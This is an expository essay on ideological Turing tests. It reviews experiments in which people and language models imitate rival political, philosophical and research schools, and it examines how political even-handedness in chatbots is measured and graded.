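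Readers from both parties scored close to zero at telling real statements from fake ones, and they did no better with statements from their own party than with statements from the other. They tended to call too many statements real. Readers also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with the party, and the pretenders scored as high as the genuine members, so they had not posed as moderates. The strength of people's own partisanship made no difference to how well they wrote or judged.

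Readers' confidence in their guesses was unrelated to whether they were right, and writers' predictions of how many readers would believe them were unrelated to how many did. So neither group's own sense of how well they did can replace the scores.

The researchers then checked whether the real and fake statements differed. Several statistical methods did no better than the readers, but a form of lasso regression, which selects the most useful predictors from a large set, classified about 70% of the statements correctly. If it made both kinds of error equally often, that accuracy corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.05. In a later analysis they added BERT, an older type of language model, and got better results.

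The imitations had therefore left traces that the readers missed. A pass in this format means only that these judges could not tell the difference in the time they had, not that the texts were equivalent. A better judge might have failed many of the pretenders. A judge with no skill would pass everyone, and a small test can miss a real difference. A tester could check whether the judges can detect anything by including a few imitations that are known to be bad.

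But the classifier's result doesn't show that the pretenders misunderstood the other party either. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it could have used anything that regularly goes with pretending, including differences in style. One reader of the post took an online version of the test and recognised a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and included a specific local anecdote. Pretenders may well leave out such details, but a statement without them can still be a faithful account of what Republicans believe. The classifier's 70% score is evidence that the impersonations were imperfect. To find out whether they also misstated Republican beliefs, someone would have to look at which features gave the fakes away and ask adherents whether those features matter.

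Human judges can also rely on the wrong features. *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* describes tests in which a blogger on religion and philosophy had people answer questionnaires once as themselves and once as the other side. The judges overestimated how reliable some signs were, and one Catholic won easily as an atheist after many of the atheist judges took one such sign as proof. When judges have to say who is real, they start looking for slips and can give less weight to the quality of the argument. Asking them to explain each decision at least lets a tester see whether the argument influenced it.

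Mike Yeomans reached a gloomier conclusion in *The straw man effect* (2022), finding that people had a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' case. He offered partisans on both sides of the American dispute over ObamaCare, the 2010 health-care law, an incentive to describe the most common arguments for and against it. He then used language-processing algorithms to compare the imitations with the genuine arguments. Political sophistication helped people describe only their own side's arguments. People also had a limited ability to tell genuine arguments from imitations.

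By Mastroianni and colleagues' standard, some of Yeomans's participants might therefore have passed. In both experiments, a computer could measure differences that people mostly could not see. Mastroianni and colleagues report that partisans understand each other, while Yeomans reports that they don't, largely because the first study used human judges as the standard and the second used the genuine arguments. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that the issues may explain the difference, or that listing arguments may be harder than writing a whole statement. The second suggestion doesn't explain why people did fairly well in the British experiment, where they also wrote lists.

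Yeomans also found that imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments, whereas the hawks of 1972 had rejected the doves' attempts as too extreme. The experiments differ in subject, period and method of comparison, so both findings may be right, and outsiders can err in either direction. A judge's "no" is much more useful if the judge also says whether the statement softened or exaggerated the school's view, since the two errors need opposite corrections.

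### Whether short texts are too easy

A reader of Experimental History objected that the experiment with Democrats and Republicans was not really a Turing test, because judges need to be able to ask why the writer thinks something and what they make of contrary evidence. The reader argued that nobody can tell from the sentence "I am a Republican" whether its writer is one, and doubted that a paragraph was very different. Another reader replied that party allegiance is especially easy to fake, because anyone can quickly learn each side's claims and values.

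This objection is largely right, because in 100 words a writer can name a few familiar positions and stop before anything difficult comes up. It applies even more strongly to the single reasons in the British experiment. For a research school, follow-up questions are often harder than the summary. A contestant who has read one page about agent foundations can write that its researchers want a theory of agency before they trust advanced systems. But when a judge asks whether the contestant would change their mind if a current model began to pursue goals of its own, the contestant has to know which premise supports which conclusion.

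The researchers accept that a 1,000-word statement or a live conversation might expose more pretenders. But they point out that real adherents might struggle to write 1,000 convincing words about their beliefs, that judges might not know what to ask, and that everyone might look suspicious under questioning. A harder format could therefore lower genuine members' scores too, so a tester would still need their scores as a baseline.

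The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues have run related live tests, which they call imitation games. A judge questions two hidden people by text message, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. According to Arsal and colleagues, judges write their own questions and typically ask six to eight. Collins uses the game to look for what he calls interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a group's language without the ability to do what the group does.

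The results depend on how much people have heard from the group they are imitating. In an extract in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins's team reports that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colours normally. The team attributes this to colour-blind people having heard others talk about colour all their lives. In a similar game, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Sighted people usually have little contact with blind people, so they have had few chances to learn how blind people talk about their lives. These results support Henderson's idea better than anything in the British experiment does, though they concern experience rather than argument.

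In these games, questioning exposed some pretenders but not others. The games don't show how many of the people who passed in writing would have failed in conversation. Finding out would require testing the same pretenders with the same judges in both formats, which none of the experiments described here did. The objection is still a good reason to distrust an easy pass.

Live questioning also has drawbacks, which led Arsal and colleagues to abandon it. Some judges ask harder questions than others, so some pretenders may face a much tougher test. In the original game the judge also compares two people directly, so a pretender can pass because the genuine member answered badly. Arsal and colleagues instead gave everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once as a member of the other group. Judges then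 read the transcripts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Each judge could assess many comparable transcripts, which suits scoring with d-prime, but nobody could ask a follow-up question. The experiment again produced evidence that people can acquire a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time among its members.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, kept the conversation format and added a second judgement. The 203 participants came from a university's student pools. In the debating part of the experiment, students prepared for 25 minutes and then argued in an anonymous chat for another 25. The two students in each pair held the same view on an issue such as abortion, but one had to defend the opposite view as if it were their own. At least three other participants read each debate and said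 who, if anyone, was pretending and who had made the better argument. To win, a debater had to convince a majority on both questions. Arguing the opposite side moved students' stated positions towards it, and students who had argued it in a debate still felt warmer towards opponents at a follow-up two to six weeks later.

The researchers combined the two judgements so that nobody could win by reciting neutral facts, or by sounding authentic without arguing well. Combining them makes sense as an incentive, but the result doesn't distinguish fidelity from strength, so a tester who collects both judgements should report them separately.

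The two debaters in this experiment shared an opinion, so a student who supported abortion rights and pretended to oppose them was arguing with another supporter. Live conversation makes a test harder only if someone in it knows what an adherent would say. The judges were also not chosen for holding the imitated view. They were whoever else was in the session, and 60% of the whole sample described themselves as liberal, so a pretender could win without any opponent of abortion reading the debate. "Authentic" here means convincing to other students, who may share the pretender's misconceptions.

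Collins has also taken such a test himself, and it is the closest precedent for a test on a research school. He spent more than forty years around physicists who study gravitational waves, including about ten years of especially intense contact, without ever doing the physics (Collins 2016, in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*). In the test he answered seven technical questions about the field, and seven of the nine physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were his. Written answers to set questions are a sensible compromise between a short essay and a conversation, because judges can compare contestants fairly and the questions can go beyond a summary that anyone could copy. Nine judges is a small panel, but a small school may not have more to offer.

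Collins doubts that he could have done this by reading. He argues that outsiders who know a field only from its journals can't tell which papers its members take seriously, because a paper that everyone in the field ignores may look just like the rest.

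## Language models speaking for named thinkers and groups

A language model learns about a research school almost entirely from text. Collins argues that people who learn this way cannot tell which of a field's papers its members take seriously. But developers train models on more text than anyone could read, so his argument may not apply to them. To find out, researchers often give a model a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a particular person or member of a group, and compare its answers with those of real people. In most of the experiments below, researchers measured the quality of the imitation statistically, without having members of the imitated group judge it.

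### A model of Daniel Dennett

An early attempt was to imitate Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose rules for criticism require a critic to restate a view to its holder's satisfaction. Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel further trained OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each question four times. For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's philosophy then tried to pick his answer from the five.

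In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), experts tried to pick Dennett's answer to each question from a set of five, the other four written by a language model. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected, so they could tell the difference, but not dependably. Their score corresponds to a d-prime slightly above 1, about the same as for a judge who sees single statements and labels 70% of them correctly. Because the model had four answers to each question, each one passed less often than the experts erred. If the mistakes fell evenly on those four, the experts took any particular one for Dennett's only about 12% of the time. The researchers warned that the model's output did not reliably represent Dennett's views.

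The experts did no better than chance on one question, which asked whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. As Schwitzgebel recounts in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), one of the model's answers was that some existing robots already have beliefs, and it mentioned the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eleven of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose what Dennett had written, which was that smart machines don't have beliefs, because they are not autonomous and can't act on them.

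In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett became known for the view that a thing has beliefs if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a good way to predict what it does, and he explicitly included chess machines. He later grew much more sceptical about AI, but this scepticism made up a small part of his work. The model's answer therefore matched most of his books but not what he thought when the researchers asked him.

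Members of a research school also change their views, so experts who know the school from its most famous papers might approve an account that its members have since abandoned. A tester should therefore ask current members and specify which period the account covers. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving recent writing more weight in training. Schwitzgebel thought this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results, though Dennett at least had written a great deal.

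### Simulated physicists and philosophers

The closest precedent for a test on rival research schools concerns a dispute in the philosophy of science. Scientific realists think that successful theories describe the world as it is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists think that theories are tools for classifying and predicting what people observe. Henne and colleagues had surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, who rated 30 statements about this dispute from 0 (seems entirely wrong) to 100 (seems exactly right). The statements ranged from "Electrons exist" to the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order of nature.

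In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) wrote a persona prompt for each of the 535 participants and had a model rate the same statements. They mainly used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, because OpenAI had released it before the survey came out, so it could not have memorised the results. The table compares the personas with the participants they represented. Its figures are points on the rating scale, except where they count statements.

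| Measure | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between human and persona means | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Statements with a gap below 10 points | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Largest gap on any statement | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| How much larger the standard deviation was among humans | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| How much higher humans scored on realism | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| How much higher personas scored on coherence | 7.7 | 5.0 |

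Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the personas' views were, on average, quite similar to those of the people. The result changed little when they repeated the physicists' part with newer models. The average gap was 8.6 with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano, a small model from a later family.

Judging whether 8.4 points is close requires an insider baseline, such as the gap between two groups of real physicists. If the physicists' ratings of a typical statement had a standard deviation of 30 points, two random halves of the 384 would differ by about 2.5 points on average. The personas' error would then be more than three times as large as this sampling noise.

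The model looks worse on the realism score, which runs from 0 for a strict instrumentalist to 100 for a strict realist. Real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers. The simulated physicists scored 7.7 points lower than the real ones, so the real philosophers' score was a closer estimate of the real physicists' score than the simulation was. The model still rated physicists as more realist than philosophers, but it shrank the difference from 4.3 points to 2.3. For a user who wants to know how two schools differ, the average error of 8 points matters less than the fact that the error here was larger than the difference between the groups.

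The averages also don't show how people disagreed. On some statements the human ratings were spread almost evenly across the scale, and on about twice as many they clustered towards one end. The personas' ratings nearly always formed a bell shape. If half the members of a school rated a statement 0 and the other half rated it 100, personas who all answered 50 would match the average perfectly, but no member would accept a statement of their view that put them in the middle. Similarly, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models could agree well with the World Values Survey on average and still misrepresent how people's answers to different questions are related.

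Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also measured how well each respondent's ratings fitted a single position. Their coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of the ratings that make up the realism score. The personas scored higher than the people, and the researchers remark, in what they admit is a provocation, that machines might be called the better philosophers. But a respondent who rates every statement 50 has a standard deviation of zero and gets the maximum score without taking a side. Some of the personas' lead could therefore come from moderate answers rather than a well-worked-out philosophy.

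The prompts for philosophers named their position in the dispute. For example, a prompt might tell the model that it was a philosopher of science who held structural realism, roughly the view that the mathematical structure of the best theories matches the structure of the world. One of the 30 statements is almost identical to that definition, so a model could rate it knowing nothing about structural realists beyond a dictionary definition of the term. The prompts for physicists left out their beliefs and gave only their field, their years of research experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied.

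Surprisingly, naming the position didn't bring the averages closer. The gap was slightly larger for philosophers than for physicists, and the philosophers' largest gap was on the statement of structural realism itself. The comparison is rough because there were fewer philosophers and they answered different prompts. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that the philosophers' results are still informative because personas with the same position but other differences gave distinct answers. However, the philosopher's prompt they print contains only the position, and a model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt.

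A tester can name the school in the prompt, because the model still has to supply the school's beliefs and reasons. If the tester also pastes in an adherent's answers, a good result may show only that the model can paraphrase them.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that their study was not a genuine Turing test, since it had no conversation and no human judge. They think a judge would probably have failed to tell the personas from the people, because the two groups' scores overlap in range. This seems doubtful, because a judge who saw a stack of questionnaires from each group could look for ratings near 0 and 100, which the people gave more often. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also report that the resemblance between a persona and the individual it imitated could be limited.

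Even a perfect match on all 30 ratings would be weaker evidence than a passed ideological Turing test. Two people can both give "Electrons exist" a 95, one because experimenters can manipulate electrons and the other because the theory that mentions them predicts well. That difference matters a great deal in a dispute about realism, but the ratings don't show it. An adherent reading a statement of the position could agree with its conclusion but object to the reason given.

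### Marks from experts and ratings from strangers

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) asked models to explain how an invented world could be just according to John Rawls and according to Robert Nozick, and marked the answers as they would mark students' essays. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they most benefit the worst-off and everyone has a fair opportunity. Nozick held that any distribution is just if it came about without violating anyone's rights. Asghari and Biały invented the world, which is inhabited by sentient geometric shapes, to make memorised answers useless. Shapes with fewer angles can join its Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles.

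All seven models, from late 2024 or earlier, recalled Rawls's theory correctly, but only four recalled Nozick's. Five applied Rawls's theory well to the shapes, and four applied Nozick's. In their mistakes about Nozick, the models filled gaps in his theory with ideas from Rawls, its best-known rival, which Nozick's followers would be unlikely to accept. Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's "justice as fairness" and difference principle to Nozick, and Llama-3.1-8B gave him the maximin principle, which political philosophers also associate with Rawls. The best answers came from QwQ-32B-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its reasoning about Nozick stalled at one point, where it wrote that his theory is more about holdings and transactions than about equality of opportunity.

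Asghari and Biały think the models did worse on Nozick probably because Rawls is better known. This is plausible, but their check doesn't settle it. They measured how predictable one famous and one less famous passage by each philosopher were to four of the models. For all four, Rawls's famous passage was more predictable than Nozick's, but his less famous passage was less predictable than Nozick's.

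Experts can see that a principle belongs to the wrong philosopher or that a conclusion doesn't follow from the theory, even if they don't hold the view themselves. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's statistics could not detect such errors. But the markers in this experiment judged the answers against their own understanding, and one of their marks is hard to explain. They credited Llama-3.1-8B with applying Rawls's theory correctly, although they also write that it had misread the scenario and taken the shapes with fewer angles to be the disadvantaged ones. They also acknowledge that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than one in bullet points.

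An adherent instead judges whether the statement is faithful. A follower of Nozick might reject an essay that would get full marks, for instance because it spends most of its length on equal opportunity before mentioning rights. Adherents can also be too lenient with a vague statement that an expert would fail. When the thinker is dead, the judges are followers, who may disagree with one another. Asghari and Biały mention that some readers have taken Rawls for a defender of the welfare state and others for an ally of trickle-down economics. If a research school is still active, a tester can usually ask its members, so relying on outside experts alone would be odd.

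Other experiments used judges who were not experts and were not recorded as adherents. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, trained Llama-2 Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, on comments and replies from sixteen Reddit communities, many of them partisan. Sixteen people rated replies without knowing where they came from. When the trained model also had a prompt describing the post, its replies averaged 3.87 out of 5 for how human they seemed, compared with 3.71 for the real replies.

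The difference is small and comes from few raters and only ten comments, and the paper describes the model's training in two conflicting ways. More importantly, the raters judged whether a reply sounded human and how provocative it was. A reply can sound like a person on Reddit and still misstate what conservatives believe. The model's replies also became more extreme when it responded to polarised discussions. Raters with no stake in the argument might well find such replies convincing, but members of the community might not recognise themselves in them.

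### Too much agreement and too much consistency

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found something similar to Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's narrow spread in much newer models, which suggests that it wasn't just a weakness of old ones. They told models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents, and had them answer the same political questions as the respondents. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the personas as among people. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as it did among people.

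GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026, gave the most extreme results. On one survey, the spread of its answers within each party was only 41% of the human figure. It may have been more consistent than the two open models partly because it gave all of a persona's answers in one reply, with its earlier answers in view. (The personas in *Can Machines Philosophize?* also rated all 30 statements in one reply.) But the open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, answered question by question and still made the same errors on all three surveys.

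Political scientists have long found that most people tend to form opinions issue by issue rather than adopt their party's views as a package, and that only the politically engaged are consistent across issues. Bang and colleagues write that the models in effect simulated a population of ideologues. They also cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt that found the same problem in simulated philosophers, whose answers to different questions were too strongly correlated.

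A model speaking for a research school may produce a member who holds every view associated with the school. Real members of the agent-foundations school are less uniform. Altair sees no need for experiments in his own work, while another defender of the field wants testable predictions. A model that combined the most typical opinion on each question could describe a researcher who doesn't exist. Every real member would then reject some part of the description, even though each sentence might be true of someone.

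*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) offers an explanation. A model given a persona still tends to produce likely text, which for a member of a group is often the view that people most commonly associate with the group. If 60% of members hold one view and 40% another, a model that always gives the more likely answer will never report the minority view. The title refers to Heidegger's "Das Man", the anonymous "they" of "they say".

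*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models exaggerated how much people's identity determined their answers, especially on political and identity-linked questions, and calls the simulated population a caricature. This does not necessarily contradict the complaint that models flatten groups, because researchers use "flattening" to mean either that differences between groups shrink or that differences within a group shrink, and the second makes identity look more decisive.

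Suppose two parties of equal size have average scores of 40 and 60 on some question, with a standard deviation of 30 within each. Party then explains 10% of the variation. If a model gets both averages exactly right but halves the standard deviation, party explains about 31%, even though the parties are no further apart. Bang and colleagues found too little variation within each party and also a gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as among people. In contrast, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's personas varied too little within each profession and differed too little between professions. So a tester can expect a model to make members of a school too alike, but can't predict from these results whether it will exaggerate or understate the distance to a rival school.

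Running the same prompt many times doesn't reveal the missing disagreement. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. These changes weakened the excessive correlations by making each persona answer more randomly. When the researchers compared repeated answers from Qwen, the personas were only 33% to 59% as reliable as people who took the survey again ten days later. Three different answers about a school from three runs may therefore be noise, and don't justify reporting three factions.

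Simulated experts show similar faults. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, compared older models with professionals who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. The models' answers varied too little and tended towards the middle of the scale. When the models imitated individual experts, however, the researchers had only six real experts for comparison. A small research school would present the same difficulty, because a handful of members can show that a model got something wrong but can't say much about how opinion is distributed.

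Models' tendency towards moderate positions matters more when judges ask follow-up questions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) studied how stances change and found that most models chose the neutral position too often and strong positions too rarely. On every topic, people were far more likely than models to keep exactly their initial stance, while models tended to make small shifts. A persona that concedes a little to each challenge will sound reasonable, but it will give up premises that real members of a school would defend.

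Models are also weak at predicting how ideological groups differ. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested preregistered predictions. Simulated respondents ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between prediction and outcome. They also predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of four ways of grouping them, but not for ideology. In a pilot on an earlier survey, the simulations had got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

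### The outsider's picture

A model can also portray a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, think this is likely, because online text rarely includes its author's identity. A text that names a group may well have been written by an outsider. A model told to answer as a member of the group may therefore draw on what outsiders have written about it.

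The study included 3,200 people and covered 16 American demographic groups. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group. The researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

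When the question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that outsiders are more likely to remark on these groups than members are. White people, for instance, seldom mention being White. The error also depended on the question. It was much less common for White people on political questions, at 15 of 48 comparisons, and it did not appear when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive.

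Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, and that its perspective came from sounds, words and feelings. The answer dwells on the trait that outsiders notice, whereas a real person with impaired vision would more likely talk about immigration itself. A model speaking for agent foundations could make the same mistake by bringing up theorems in answer to every question.

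The mechanism may apply to research schools too, though Wang and colleagues didn't study any. A member can write a paper on decision theory without mentioning the school, while a critic of the school almost has to name it. So prompting a model with the school's name may be a poor way to get it to reproduce what members say to each other.

However, members might accept an answer that resembles an outsider's imitation. In Brand and colleagues' British experiment, vegans rated non-vegans' imitations only slightly below genuine vegan reasons. Wang and colleagues checked that members' and outsiders' answers differed, but they measured similarity between texts and didn't ask members whether they accepted the models' answers. A tester would need to ask, because members may not care about a difference in wording but may care a lot about a small difference in a premise.

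Replacing the group's label with a personal name helped in some cases. When Wang and colleagues used names common among Black Americans, answers to questions about experience and politics were often closer to what Black participants had written, though they still didn't fully match it. They reason that online text appears with its author's name more often than with the author's race. The nearest equivalent for a school would be to name one of its researchers. This could bring the model's answers closer to members' own writing, but they would give only one member's view, and perhaps an old one, as with Dennett.

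A longer description can also help. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave models detailed life stories for simulated Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers came closer to those of real partisans than when the prompt contained only a short biography or an instruction to portray someone. In most settings, though, the models still reproduced Republicans less accurately than Democrats.

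## Whether models argue opposing sides equally well

A model that imitates Republicans less accurately than Democrats may still argue both parties' cases equally well. Complaints about political bias in chatbots conflate three properties. A model may lean to one side, expressing that side's positions when someone asks for its view. It may argue one side more willingly, for instance by writing an essay for gun control and declining to write one against it. And its arguments for one side may be worse. Neither lean nor willingness determines how well a model argues, just as a lawyer can write an excellent brief for a party she votes against. A user who wants a rival view explained cares mostly about the quality of the explanation, but developers and researchers have mostly measured lean and willingness.

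### Which side models lean to

Researchers often measure a model's political lean with questionnaires. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. They placed 96.3% of the models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, a popular online test with an economic and a social axis. They also tried ten differently worded prompts on seven of the models. On every axis they tested, differences between models explained at least 90% of the variation and wording explained less than 2%, so the lean was stable, at least on multiple-choice questions.

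It is less clear what the social axis measures. It supposedly runs from libertarian to authoritarian, but the models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes to authority and a strong correlation (0.72) with cultural progressivism. A "libertarian" score may therefore mostly indicate cultural progressivism.

The same models then labelled the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and their questionnaire positions did not significantly predict their errors. This suggests that lean doesn't carry over to other tasks, but the evidence is weak because nearly all the models were in the same quadrant, which left little variation in lean to compare with their errors.

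*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' apparent moderation came from strong positions that cancelled out. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. In an experiment in the same paper, voters who discussed an issue with a model shifted their attitudes by over 10 percentage points more when it was instructed to argue one side. Without such instructions, the models had no detectable effect. A user's instructions about what to argue may therefore matter much more than the model's own leaning.

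Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had ordinary users judge the political slant of models' answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, because they wanted answers closer to what people see in practice. On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that users compared anonymous answers head to head, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

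Both parties saw the same slant, so the result is hard to attribute to Republican suspicion. But the readers were judging a model's answers to questions, and nobody asked Republicans whether those answers stated Republicans' reasons correctly. In this experiment, a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, but it also made the answers more ambivalent. A reader can find an ambivalent answer neutral even if it describes the Republican position badly.

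### Anthropic's Paired Prompts test

Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that its Claude models should be able to give the best case for most viewpoints and pass the ideological Turing test by "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". This treats the strongest case for a view and a faithful statement of it as the same thing. The models should also avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and stay accurate. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic put the test into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation in its consumer app. Developers who build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

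Anthropic also uses what it calls character training, in which it rewards the model for answers closer to a written list of traits. The traits are in the first person, and the company has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. One is to explain different perspectives with nuance and not defend only liberal or only conservative positions. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. A third is not to use rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

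These traits are sensible when a model speaks in its own voice. They fit less well when it is asked to speak as an adherent, who is easy to identify as liberal or conservative and usually wants to change people's minds. A model with these traits might tone down both sides' arguments equally. Anthropic describes the training as experimental and doesn't report whether this happens.

Anthropic built an automated test from pairs of prompts that address the same contentious topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. There are 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, identifying research that supports a position, and saying whether the model would support it.

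A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, then scores the answers on three criteria. The even-handedness score measures whether both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The opposing-perspectives score measures whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with a sentence beginning "however". The refusal score measures whether the model declined the request.

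The grader produces a probability that a pair is even-handed. As Anthropic explains in the documentation for its code, a pair passes if this probability is above 0.5, so that

even-handedness score = pairs with a probability above 0.5 ÷ all pairs

A score of 94% therefore means that 94% of pairs passed, not that the arguments for one side were 94% as good as those for the other. A pair that the grader found barely acceptable counts as much as a pair of equally excellent essays.

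The table gives the even-handedness scores from November 2025. All six models are now old.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

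Anthropic considers the top four models about equal. The differences further down are larger, but the test conditions differed. Claude had a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to require the behaviour being tested, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's 89% may differ from what ChatGPT users got.

Refusals were rare in 2025. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok 4. So refusals can't explain most of Llama's low even-handedness score. It usually argued both sides but, according to the grader, not equally well.

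Later Claude models have scored close to the top of the scale. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, failures fell from about 69 to about 23. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

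The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, reports that in October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and the two models passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. The results are reassuring, but the test is too small to confirm the 99%, since even a model that passes all 36 pairs could have a true pass rate of about 90%.

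Scores of 98% or 99% leave little room for the test to show improvement. The newest models may treat the two sides almost equally, or the remaining differences may be too subtle for a grader that only has to decide whether a pair is more likely even-handed than not. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so outsiders can check the work, but developers can also train their models on the test, deliberately or by accident. The pairs mainly cover American politics. The model gives only one reply to each prompt, so a high score doesn't show how well it would defend either side against follow-up questions.

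### How far to trust the model grader

A Claude grader could be biased towards Claude models. It showed no crude favouritism in 2025, when it scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also had other models grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of even-handedness judgements and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

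These percentages look better than they are because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would both pass a pair 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of pairs. The average score in the table is close to 90%, so 82% is a fair rough baseline. Agreement of 92% is a little more than halfway from that baseline to perfect agreement. That is decent, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about the few pairs that might be biased, which are the ones a tester most wants to find.

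Models may also grade more consistently than people without being more correct, since two models that learned from similar text could overlook the same faults. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether a pair is even-handed, that disagreement might be the most useful result of the test. Anthropic's post doesn't give the human graders' politics.

According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders' results differed most on Llama 4, so Anthropic examined the answers by hand. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and people saw it differently. It had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better arguments, evidence and organisation. Claude had failed both kinds of pair. Claude's grades were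 correct by Anthropic's published definition, since an answer that avoids the request doesn't engage with it to a similar depth.

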